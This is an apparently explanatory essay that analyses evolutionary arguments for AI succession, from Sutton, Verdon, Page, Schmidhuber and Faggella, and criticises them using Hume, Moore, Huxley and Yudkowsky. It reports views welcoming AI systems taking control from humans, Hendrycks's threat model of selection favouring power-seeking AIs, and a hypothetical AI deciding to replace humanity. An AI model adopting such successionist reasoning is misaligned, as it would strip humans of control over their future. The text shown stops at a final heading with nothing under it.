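# The naturalistic-fallacy critique of evolutionary arguments for AI succession

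## The evolutionary arguments for AI succession

AI succession is the prospect of AI systems replacing humans as the beings that control the future. A simple way to raise the question is to ask why AI should not replace Homo sapiens if Homo sapiens replaced the Neanderthals. Some technologists, including a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and a co-founder of Google, see AI succession as the next step in a process far older than humanity, and think people should welcome it or at least accept it.

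AI succession could leave humans extinct, or living on in comfort while AI systems make every important decision. Successionism is the view that succession would be good or that people should welcome it, so merely expecting it does not make someone a successionist. An evolutionary argument here is any argument that succession is good or acceptable because it continues biological or cosmic evolution.

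Other writers classify these views differently. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), reserves "AI successionists" for people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong to hold AIs down or even to align them with human values, and would accept human extinction as a result. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace the biological species, so long as the posthumans are transformed versions of people now alive. A newer word, "handoverism", overlaps with both views. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control to an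 all-powerful AI, and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports doing so. A handover is a form of succession, but its supporters need not mention evolution, since they may simply expect a benevolent AI to govern better.

### Natural, inevitable, good

People tend to conflate three claims about AI succession. The first is that it is natural, meaning that AI would displace humans through the same kind of process that produced humans. The second is that it is inevitable, which is a prediction that nobody will prevent it. The third is that it is good, which is a value judgment, and a person can accept either of the other claims without making it.

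Some people expect AI to take over from humanity but don't welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who thought that superintelligence was now unstoppable and that humanity would be permanently disempowered as a result. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he feared it less than everyone dying. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) accepts more of the successionists' factual claims. He argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that gain power at human expense, which makes a takeover natural in a fairly strict Darwinian sense. He finds the idea of welcoming it "deeply alarming".

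The word "good" is also ambiguous here. The forum post *why i am not a successionist* accepts that if human extinction were nearly certain, it would be worth trying to leave a worthy AI behind, but it rejects choosing the AI over human descendants on the grounds that the AI would be better. Someone can accept the fallback and still think succession would be a catastrophe.

### Sutton's four steps and four stages

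Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the Turing Award for 2024. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, asked him about succession, and Sutton replied with an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
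2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

The first step rules out the most obvious obstacle to succession, a collective decision to stop. The second and third imply that something more intelligent than humans will exist, and the fourth implies that its intelligence will give it control. Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, although he leaves open whether the successors will be AIs or AI-augmented humans.

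These four steps yield a prediction, but they do not establish whether the predicted outcome is desirable. Sutton acknowledges this, telling Patel that the possibilities include "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes". He gives separate reasons for welcoming succession.

One of Sutton's reasons for welcoming AI succession is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would be the culmination of that effort. Another comes from taking what he calls the point of view of the universe. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, have intelligent children without having a theory of intelligence. Designers who understand how something works can change it deliberately and quickly. AIs would be the first designed things that can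 themselves design, and Sutton imagines a future in which AIs build other AIs and replication disappears. He counts this shift to design among four great stages of the universe: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed entities. He thinks people should be proud to bring about the fourth.

Sutton uses "evolution" to mean the development of the cosmos, in which Darwinian evolution is one stage. His argument is therefore not strictly an argument from natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving copies become more common. Natural selection works on things that replicate, and Sutton expects design to replace replication.

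He also has more down-to-earth reasons. He considers humanity's record "far from perfect" and argues that people who think the present state of the world is bad should be more open to change. He warns against feeling entitled because humans were here first. He also wants change to be voluntary, which is slightly at odds with his view that it is inevitable.

Neanderthals came up in the interview after Patel remarked that even future generations of ordinary humans might turn out in ways that would worry people today. Sutton asked whether he meant that "we are like the Neanderthals" and that Homo sapiens might give rise to a new group of people. (Neanderthals were closer to cousins of modern humans than to ancestors.) His question was about kinship, and none of the four steps depends on it. Patel answered that kinship would not reassure him much, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily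 hand power to a future generation of them.

Sutton takes the unusual position that "it's our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to regard them as alien and be horrified. He admitted to finding this odd, because people hold one attitude or the other so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice. If it is a choice, though, the history of the universe does not determine whether people regard AIs as kin.

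In the interview, Sutton takes several minutes to move from predicting AI succession to welcoming it. He does so much faster in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, where he writes that one can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride.

### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon (Based Beff Jezos on X), set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. Verdon starts from thermodynamics, rather than from politics and the progress of research as Sutton does.

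His starting point is dissipative adaptation, an idea he takes from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter with a steady supply of outside energy, on this account, tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture the energy and dissipate it more effectively. The mathematics comes from statistical physics, from results that bear the names of Jarzynski and Crooks. In Crooks's version the odds of a process running forwards and not in reverse grow exponentially with the entropy (loosely, the disorder) that it produces:

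P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. Verdon infers that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy able to do work) and convert it into entropy.

He then derives life and society from the same principle. More organisms consume more energy, so thermodynamics favours matter that copies itself, and evolution becomes a special case of dissipative adaptation. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. States and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for those resources, and capitalism, which directs resources to whatever is useful to civilisation, is a form of intelligence. Verdon adds Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which a population's average fitness rises at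 a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. He reads the theorem as a case against heavy regulation, because less variety means slower adaptation.

Verdon moves from description to aims when he writes that e/acc should help accelerate the process as well as acknowledge it, and should follow the "will of the universe" (his quotation marks). By this he means the thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that extract more free energy. Humans have no reserved place in such a future. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", partly because most free energy lies beyond the solar system and Verdon thinks intelligence must move into non-biological forms to reach it. He responds to the worry that the successors might be clever without being conscious by arguing that such "zombie" minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage.

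Near its end, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues, without relying on physics, that human intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged if every species in our evolutionary tree had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself". On this argument, readers exist because earlier creatures did not stand in the way of what came after them, so they are badly placed to stand in the way now. *why i am not a successionist* reports a related argument that anyone who endorses chimpanzees evolving into humans should also endorse an accurate but much faster simulation of the process.

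### Page, Schmidhuber and the Worthy Successor symposium

The tradition predates Verdon and Sutton. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and names the Google co-founder Larry Page as its most influential exponent. Tegmark watched Page debate Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. By his account, Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than try to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life should spread through the Galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page at times called him a "specieist", meaning someone who treats certain life forms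 as inferior merely because they are made of silicon.

Musk's position has since become less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took Musk to be endorsing humanity's replacement.

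Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, joined the Tokyo company Sakana AI as chief scientific advisor in September 2026, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026). He has held a similar view for years, in a more consoling tone. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* (2017), he predicted that humans would no longer be at the top of creation and that AIs would spread across the Milky Way in a way humans never could. He said people should be "delighted" to take part in the universe's step towards greater complexity. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he goes further and says the universe "wants" to take this step.

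By September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, had organised an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Samuel attended for Vox and found staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. Faggella compared humanity to a torch and consciousness to the flame it carries. If AI could carry the flame further and generate kinds of bliss and value that humans cannot conceive of, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Some guests hoped to merge with machines, while a researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

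Few people hold such beliefs, but those who do are in positions "of great influence", according to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes from *The Wall Street Journal*.

### The argument in numbered form

These thinkers disagree about a good deal, including whether humans survive, but their evolutionary arguments have a common skeleton. Its premises about the past and the future are claims of fact. The conclusion says what is good and what people should do, and to reach it the argument needs a bridge premise, a value claim that connects the facts to the verdict. (David Hume and G. E. Moore supplied the classic objections to leaving that premise out.)

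These thinkers justify the step from what evolution does to what is desirable in different ways, if at all. Sutton asks people to take pride in a great transition. Verdon speaks of the will of the universe, though in one place he states the value openly as a condition: "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Page paired "natural" with "desirable". The argument from evolutionary forks needs a slightly different premise, that anyone glad of past successions must accept the next one. Faggella's flame argument starts from a separate value, conscious experience, and relies much less on evolution. Sutton relies most on the premise that succession is inevitable, which someone already convinced that succession is desirable could leave out.

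With the bridge written in, the shared argument runs as follows:

1. The universe has produced ever more complex and capable forms, and newer ones have displaced older ones, as Homo sapiens displaced the Neanderthals.
2. AI systems more intelligent than humans would be the next such form, and AI succession the next such displacement.
3. Nobody can prevent this in the long run.
4. *(The missing value premise.)* Whatever continues this process is good, or at least deserves a welcome.
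5. Therefore AI succession is good, or at least people should welcome it.

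## Hume's and Moore's objections, and how successionists can answer them

The evolutionary argument needs its fourth premise, that whatever continues the evolutionary process is good or at least deserves a welcome, because its other premises only describe the past and predict the future. In Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explained the need for such a premise. He had noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is or is not the case, then switch without warning to statements about what ought or ought not to be. He thought this change was easy to miss but very important, because "ought" expresses a new relation, and the writer must explain how it follows from statements that don't contain it. Philosophers now call this the is-ought gap.

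Because of the is-ought gap, Hendrycks can consistently expect natural selection to favour AIs over humans and not welcome the result. But the gap doesn't show that succession would be bad, and it is a problem for some arguments against succession too. For example, some opponents may argue that the human species ought to survive because humans evolved to want it to, but this also derives an "ought" from an "is".

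Hume thought the missing moral premise comes from our own feelings. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he wrote, you find passions, motives and thoughts, but you don't find its vice until you look within yourself and find disapproval. If he was right, Sutton's "point of view of the universe" is a poor source of values, because approval and disapproval belong to the observer. But the gap between facts and moral conclusions does not depend on this theory, since people who believe in objective moral truths also need a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion.

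### Three bridge premises and an infection

A bridge premise is a general claim, so it also applies to cases that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a patient takes an antibiotic for a bacterial infection. The drug kills most of the bacteria, but a few survive because of a mutation, and they multiply until the patient's immune system can't clear them. Natural selection has replaced the susceptible strain with a newer, better-adapted one, which may kill the patient. Anyone who welcomes AI succession on evolutionary grounds needs a premise that does not also imply that this outcome is good.

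The premise that what evolution produces is good fails, since evolution produced the resistant bacteria that infected the patient. A successionist could reply that evolution is good on the whole and that the infection is an exception. That is reasonable, but AI succession may also be an exception. A successionist could also point out that the bacteria are no more complex than the patient, and that the process worth continuing is the growth of complexity and capability. In that case, the premise should be about complexity or capability, since that is what matters.

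A second candidate premise is that the more capable should prevail. If "capable" means able to win the contest, the premise endorses every winner, including bacteria that kill a patient. Successionists usually mean "intelligent", and the premise then correctly favours the patient, who is more intelligent than the bacteria. But suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. Under the premise, the more intelligent patient should get the dose because of that intelligence, which few people would accept. A successionist might limit the premise to very large differences in intelligence, or to differences between species. That limit would need a justification, and natural selection can't supply one, because it favours whatever leaves more copies, whether intelligent or not.

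The third candidate is that people should welcome the inevitable, which Sutton comes close to assuming in the abstract of his talk. Suppose no drug will work and the patient is certain to die. That certainty gives the doctors a reason to stop futile treatment and the family a reason to prepare, but it gives nobody a reason to be glad. Inevitability can remove a duty to prevent something, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but it can't make a bad outcome good.

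The argument that succession is "inevitable in the long run" is even weaker. Bacteria will probably evolve resistance to any new antibiotic eventually, and doctors respond by prescribing it sparingly so that it works for longer. Decades of delay matter a great deal to the people who live through them. The argument also creates a difficulty for anyone who, like Verdon, wants to speed the process up. Human choices can help it along only if they can change its timing or character, in which case people still have something to decide.

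The prediction can also discourage people from asking the question. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, as warning that people who accept artificial general intelligence as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built".

### Moore's open question

Treating the bridge premise as a definition would protect it from counterexamples. If "good" meant "more evolved", then "the more evolved is good" would be true in the same way as "bachelors are unmarried", and the bacteria would be no objection. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no such definition can be correct. He called the attempt to define "good" as some other property the naturalistic fallacy.

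Moore argues in the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that whatever definition of "good" someone offers, it always makes sense to ask whether the thing so defined is good. His example is the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". A person can understand this and still wonder whether it is good to desire to desire something, which is a different question from whether they desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore concludes that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are different notions.

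The same test works on "more evolved". Suppose everyone agrees that AI systems are the most evolved things on Earth. It still makes sense to ask whether they are better, but not whether they are more evolved. Moore does not deny that everything more evolved could also be better, but somebody would have to show it.

Hume's objection is that the successionist's inference needs a further premise, and Moore's is that the successionist can't get that premise just from the meaning of moral terms.

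### Moore on Spencer

In the next chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore turns to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, the best-known evolutionary moralist of his day. Spencer had traced how conduct evolved from warlike to industrial and cooperative forms, and concluded that it "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore replies that Spencer had shown at most that such conduct is more evolved. His argument also required him to show that more evolved conduct is better, and he did not seem to notice that he had skipped this step.

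Moore treats Spencer more fairly than popular accounts suggest. He finds Spencer's language too loose to show that Spencer firmly believed "better" means "more evolved", and he thinks the French philosopher Guyau would have been a clearer example. Elsewhere Spencer holds that life is good only if it brings a surplus of agreeable feeling. On that view, pleasure makes conduct good, and evolution is at best a sign of where to find pleasure. Moore adds that more life need not mean more pleasure, since a small quantity of intensely happy life could contain more pleasure than a vast quantity of life barely worth living. This is a difficulty for any successionist who treats the spread of life through the galaxy as good in itself.

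Moore also separates Darwin's theory from the idea of progress. He says "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of "the fittest to survive". Some of his contemporaries supposed that "higher races" had shown a tendency to outlive lower ones such as the North American Indians. Moore remarks drily, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." He also argues that if the Earth gradually cooled, a species that people think far lower than themselves might outlive them, and Darwin's theory would explain that equally well.

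Moore regards natural selection as a law, but the rise from lower to higher forms as a historical process that depended on particular conditions. Under other conditions, the same law would produce decline. The first premise of the argument for succession is that the universe has produced ever more complex and capable forms. This premise describes a historical process of that kind, and it does not follow that the process will continue.

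Moore allows that someone may judge evolution to have been progress on the whole, but this is already an ethical judgment, and it cannot be used to decide whether a particular new development is an improvement. He also allows that evolution might be a reliable sign of what is good, provided that someone has first worked out what is good and checked that the two coincide. He rejects the view that people should move in the direction of evolution simply because it is the direction of evolution. Verdon's advice to follow the "will of the universe" comes very close to this view, at least where he does not make it conditional on wanting more intelligence in the universe.

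### Several mistakes under one name

Critics of successionism often use "naturalistic fallacy" for any step from "natural" to "good". Philosophers have also used the phrase loosely. PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* lists three uses: defining moral concepts in non-moral terms, identifying moral properties with natural ones, and deriving an "ought" from premises that contain only an "is". Moore's objection covers the first two, because he did not sharply distinguish concepts from properties, and the third is Hume's objection.

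The plain appeal to nature is the argument that succession is natural, natural things are good, and succession is therefore good. Hume's objection doesn't apply, because the second premise is a value claim. Moore's needn't apply either, because someone can believe that natural things are good without thinking that "good" means "natural". The argument fails because the second premise is false, since infections are natural but not good.

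A few pages after the passage on "ought", Hume attacked the premise that what is natural is good by asking what "natural" means. If it means "not miraculous", everything that happens is natural, including both virtue and vice. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is about as unnatural as brutality. If it means "not artificial", all actions are unnatural, because people perform them by design. AI succession would be natural only in the first sense, because it would break no laws of physics, and an international treaty that stopped it would be natural in that sense too.

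The distinction matters because the strict charge, Moore's fallacy, seldom applies to successionists. Sutton, Page and Verdon, for instance, do not define "good". The better objection is that they leave out the value premise, or that the one they seem to rely on fails when applied to other cases.

### Could "good" be a natural property after all?

Many philosophers think that Moore's argument fails. William Frankena objected in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) that it begs the question, because Moore assumes that "pleasure is good" is not true by definition, which his opponent denies. Moore's defenders answer that the sentence doesn't look like a tautology. Critics reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, that a correct definition can be surprising, because people may use a concept without being fully aware of what it contains. The defenders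 respond that a correct definition normally comes to seem obvious after enough thought, and that no definition of "good" ever has.

In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, Prior held that Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism. A successionist would be inconsistent in this way if they treated "the more evolved is better" as true by definition when challenged, but as an exciting discovery the rest of the time. If the claim is only a definition, it gives nobody a reason to welcome AI succession.

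A more influential objection to Moore's argument dates from the 1970s. "Water" and "H2O" are different concepts, and chemists had to discover that they refer to the same substance because the meanings of the words don't reveal it. Similarly, goodness might be identical to some natural property even though "good" does not mean the same as any natural term. Moore's open question would then show that two concepts differ, but not that they refer to different properties.

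Derek Parfit replied that the concept of water has a gap for science to fill, because water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. He argued that the concept of goodness has no such gap, because goodness isn't whatever plays some such role. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons added a thought experiment about two worlds in which different properties play the role that supposedly fixes the meaning of "good". If the analogy with water held, a speaker in one world who called something good and a speaker in the other who denied it would mean different things by "good" and so wouldn't disagree, but intuitively they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether Moore's argument survives this debate.

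Even if Moore's argument fails, a successionist gains little. Frankena's objection shows that Moore has not ruled out natural definitions of "good", and the analogy with water shows how goodness might be a natural property, but neither shows which property it is. The evolutionary argument works only if goodness is evolutionary success or something close to it, and pleasure or the satisfaction of desires would fit what people already call good far better. Chemists could identify water with H2O because H2O explained how water behaves. Evolutionary success does not explain why people call kindness good and plagues bad, since plagues are often very successful. Discoveries can correct some of the judgments people start with, but a theory that counts every thriving infection as good is probably about something other than goodness.

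### Stating the value openly

Successionists' best answer is to stop relying on evolution and say what they think is valuable. Faggella, who organised the Worthy Successor symposium, comes closest to this. Under his written definition, quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, such a successor would surpass the whole human race in capability, intelligence, and "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". His notes for The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his interview series, openly use a value word when they describe posthuman intelligences that "deserve" to steer the future.

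He puts great weight on conscious experience. In Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, the conversation turns to the possibility of posthuman bliss. The full title of The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, an episode with the British cosmologist, makes consciousness a condition: if they're conscious, we should step aside. Faggella's other central value is what he calls "potentia", a Latin word for power or capacity. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

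1. Conscious experience and potentia are what make a future valuable, whoever has them.
2. Some AI systems could have far more of both than humanity ever will.
3. The beings that can realise the most value should steer the future.
4. Therefore, if such systems exist, they should steer the future.

This argument commits no fallacy. Its first and third premises are value claims, which is what Hume asked for, and neither has to be a definition, so Moore's open question does not apply to it. People can still reject the argument. Someone who gives extra weight to humanity because it is their own species will probably deny the third premise, and many people doubt that AI systems will be conscious.

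But evolution no longer helps justify the conclusion. The argument would be just as strong if biologists discovered that complexity had never increased in the history of life. And if AI were the next stage of evolution but felt nothing, the argument would give no support to replacing humans with it, at least as far as consciousness is concerned.

The word "subsequently" is a weak point in Faggella's definition because it suggests that moral value follows from capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. The resistant bacteria have the ability to survive too, and Moore's question is as open here as it was for Spencer. Faggella can avoid this difficulty by placing moral value in consciousness and treating survival as a means of preserving consciousness.

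Opponents have also attacked value premises of this type directly. In a 2026 essay against successionism, one critic complains that technologists pick an impressive scientific word, declare it the source of all value, and never check what would happen if someone maximised it. Complexity is a common choice. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pattern, and random noise scores highest because no program can compress it. Entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas, and negentropy, roughly its opposite, is highest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. The critic suspects that "intelligence" avoids this problem only because nobody can define it mathematically, and that Faggella adopted "potentia" because every familiar word had a silly implication.

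This argument is convincing against complexity and entropy. Verdon's physics is especially vulnerable if it is read as a theory of value, since it favours futures that turn more free energy into entropy. But the examples show only that more of a single quantity is not always better, not that the quantity has no value. A human-centred ethics that maximised pleasure alone would have similar problems.

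Several readers replied that successionists need not maximise anything. The essay had compared them to someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. One commenter described a forest that would be better by ordinary standards, with redwood-sized trees, natural handholds and walkways between them, peaches and walnuts to pick, glowing mushrooms for light, and no ticks. The same commenter imagined a person decades from now who knows a compassionate, intelligent and poetic AI and would rather leave it as a descendant than have biological children. That preference is based on familiar values, not a formula. Another reader took potentia to mean growth in the complexity of life that respects individual people, and thought it more useful to ask what kind of process should govern the future than whether humans or AIs should.

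These replies answer the charge that successionism maximises one number, but only for a much more modest form of it. The commenter with the better forest would not want that forest to replace every other on Earth, and a person who chooses an AI as an heir has not chosen one for everybody else.

### What evolutionary facts can do

People can still learn from evolution what is possible and what is likely, which Moore thought was a real if humble service to ethics. Verdon uses evolution this way when he argues that intelligent but unconscious "zombie" successors would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Whether he is right is a factual question, and the answer would matter to Faggella, whose second premise requires conscious AIs.

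Evolutionary evidence can also count against a premise. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) challenges the assumption that general intelligence is a supremely successful biological strategy. Homo sapiens has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years with little change in form, and cyanobacteria have lasted perhaps 3 billion years. Bacteria also make up the second-largest share of the Earth's biomass, after plants. The animals that survived the mass extinction 66 million years ago tended to be small and have broad diets, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz adds that humans may be the only species whose survival strategy has produced threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics.

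If Klotz is right, successionists can't assume that more intelligent successors would last, which matters to anyone who wants those successors to carry consciousness into the far future. But his comparison is less damaging than it looks. He compares a single species with horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria, which are whole groups of species. He also concedes that people can only observe the lineages that happened to survive, and that AI may not share the weaknesses of biological intelligence. A short record also doesn't refute Sutton's claim that the most intelligent things gain power, because a species can gain great power and then die out.

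Klotz anticipates the objection that he is drawing an "ought" from the fossil record. He grants that evolutionary success is no guide to what people should do, and says he uses it only to dispute a factual premise in the case for building general intelligence. He bases his own conclusion that developers have a duty of caution on two additional value premises, a precautionary principle about irreversible harm and obligations to any conscious beings that people create.

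## Why alignment writers say evolution has no goals worth deferring to

In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, ten years before Moore published *Principia Ethica*, the biologist T. H. Huxley argued that moralists should not look to evolution for guidance. Huxley was the best-known public defender of Darwin's theory, and he agreed that people's moral feelings had evolved. But their immoral feelings had evolved too, so a thief or a murderer follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does. Knowing how both kinds of feeling arose gives nobody a new reason to prefer one to the other.

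Huxley suspected that the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled people because "fittest" suggests "best". Like Moore after him, he used the example of a cooling climate to show that the fittest organisms are not always the best.

Hume's and Moore's objections leave open the possibility that evolution happens to lead somewhere good. Huxley was more pessimistic. He argued that success in the struggle for existence had depended on seizing and keeping whatever one could, while virtue requires restraint and helping others. He concluded that moral progress depends on "combating" evolution in nature, which he called the cosmic process, rather than imitating it or running away from it. He thought a society should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

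This overstates the conflict. Huxley himself points out that wolves can hunt in packs only because they don't attack one another during the chase, so some restraint helps animals survive. *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, an early response to the lecture, quotes a reviewer who compared the lecture's sharp division between humanity and nature to St Paul's doctrine of nature and grace. In a note to the published text, Huxley conceded that the ethical process is strictly speaking part of evolution, just as a governor, the device that limits a steam engine's speed, is part of the engine. If a society's efforts to restrain competition are part of evolution, an effort to prevent AI succession would be too, so wanting to continue evolution gives no reason to choose succession over preventing it.

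### No planner and no single direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped to found the field of AI alignment (the attempt to give AI systems goals that people would endorse), denies that biological evolution is one process with one direction. Huxley, by contrast, wrote as though people faced one cosmic process. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky begins with how a trait spreads, using the rattlesnake's rattle as an example. Genes for better rattles became more common because snakes that had them left more descendants, perhaps by keeping predators away. Nobody chose rattles over other options, and they did not evolve for the benefit of people who might step on a snake.

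Selection also has no foresight. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that carry their signals, and the nerves create a blind spot where they pass back through the retina. Some other animals have the light-sensitive cells in front. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves at the same time, but no single mutation does both, and an animal with only half the redesign would be blind.

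Foxes have evolved to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape foxes, whereas nobody would design a toaster with one part that sends electricity to the coils and another that blocks it. Yudkowsky explains that there are as many "evolutions" as there are breeding populations. Fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits. Someone who wanted to side with evolution would have no basis for choosing between the fox and the rabbit, or between humans and AIs. If the AIs won, their lineages would have succeeded and the human one would have failed, but this would not have advanced any goal of evolution as a whole.

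Much of the suffering in nature doesn't even help the animals that survive and reproduce. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive, and anaesthetising the caterpillar as well would take a wasp almost no extra effort. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They will have no more calves, so a quick death wouldn't leave them with fewer descendants. These ways of reducing suffering haven't evolved because a gene spreads only if it leads to more copies of itself. Yudkowsky compares selection to water flowing downhill and calls it "equally benevolent".

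Within a single species, selection does consistently favour inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes what people would be like if they cared only about inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they threatened survival. A woman past menopause would look after her grandchildren until she became too ill to be useful, and then kill herself.

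People don't pursue fitness itself because brains evolved millions of years before anyone had the concept. Selection could only favour brains that found reward in things that tended to go with reproduction, such as fatty food, sex and strong alliances. When humans became able to plan far ahead, they planned how to get more of these things, and they still wanted them after the link with reproduction had broken. Contraception is the clearest example, since people use it to keep the pleasure of sex while avoiding offspring.

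Taken literally, obeying evolution would mean having as many surviving descendants as possible and helping relatives do the same, not building AIs, which carry no human genes. A successionist can answer that AIs would inherit human ideas, as Moravec's title *Mind Children* suggests, or that "evolution" here means the growth of intelligence and complexity over billions of years. But selection among human genes doesn't favour either of these for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks humans evolved tastes for novelty, complexity and elegance. Someone who picks out rising complexity as the part of life's history worth continuing is probably applying those tastes.

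### Yudkowsky's earlier case for superintelligence

Yudkowsky once wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible because he believed it would necessarily be supremely moral. *My Childhood Death Spiral* recalls how he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to smarter-than-human intelligence, in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought this was plainly false. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee.

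By 1997 he was trying to prove that building one was right, with an either-or argument that he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth the same, and building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else. If it does, humans have failed for so long to agree on what the meaning is that they need a superintelligence to find it. Writing p for the probability that life has meaning, the argument comes to this:

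expected gain from building = p × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is always zero, so people can act as if they knew life had meaning. Yudkowsky also answered the warning that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either doing so was right, or nothing was right, in which case building the superintelligence couldn't be wrong.

The arithmetic is sound, since a case in which all options are equally good can't favour any of them. But in the other case, he wrongly treated "right" as if it meant "what any sufficiently intelligent mind would feel compelled to do", and he later noticed that he had never stated this assumption. Without it, human lives could matter and the superintelligence could know what people mean by "right", yet still kill them because it doesn't care.

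The younger Yudkowsky had also heard the objection that an "ought" can come only from another "ought". He answered that, by the same reasoning, a cause can come only from another cause, so nothing exists. He decided that the solution must lie beyond human understanding, which gave him one more reason to build a superintelligence. The older Yudkowsky thinks he was planning around a gap in his own understanding, and that he would have found it if he had examined his own position as harshly as other people's.

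His early view didn't depend on evolution, but successionists who expect cleverer beings to be better ones need something like it. Hendrycks divides the hope that intelligent AIs will be safe because they are moral into three premises:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know about morality will act on it.

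He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three premises. For example, a powerful AI that accepted utilitarianism, and so aimed at the greatest total pleasure, might decide that humans use too much space and energy and that AIs should replace them. A committed successionist could accept that result and drop the second premise, but would still need the first and third.

### Would the AIs themselves benefit?

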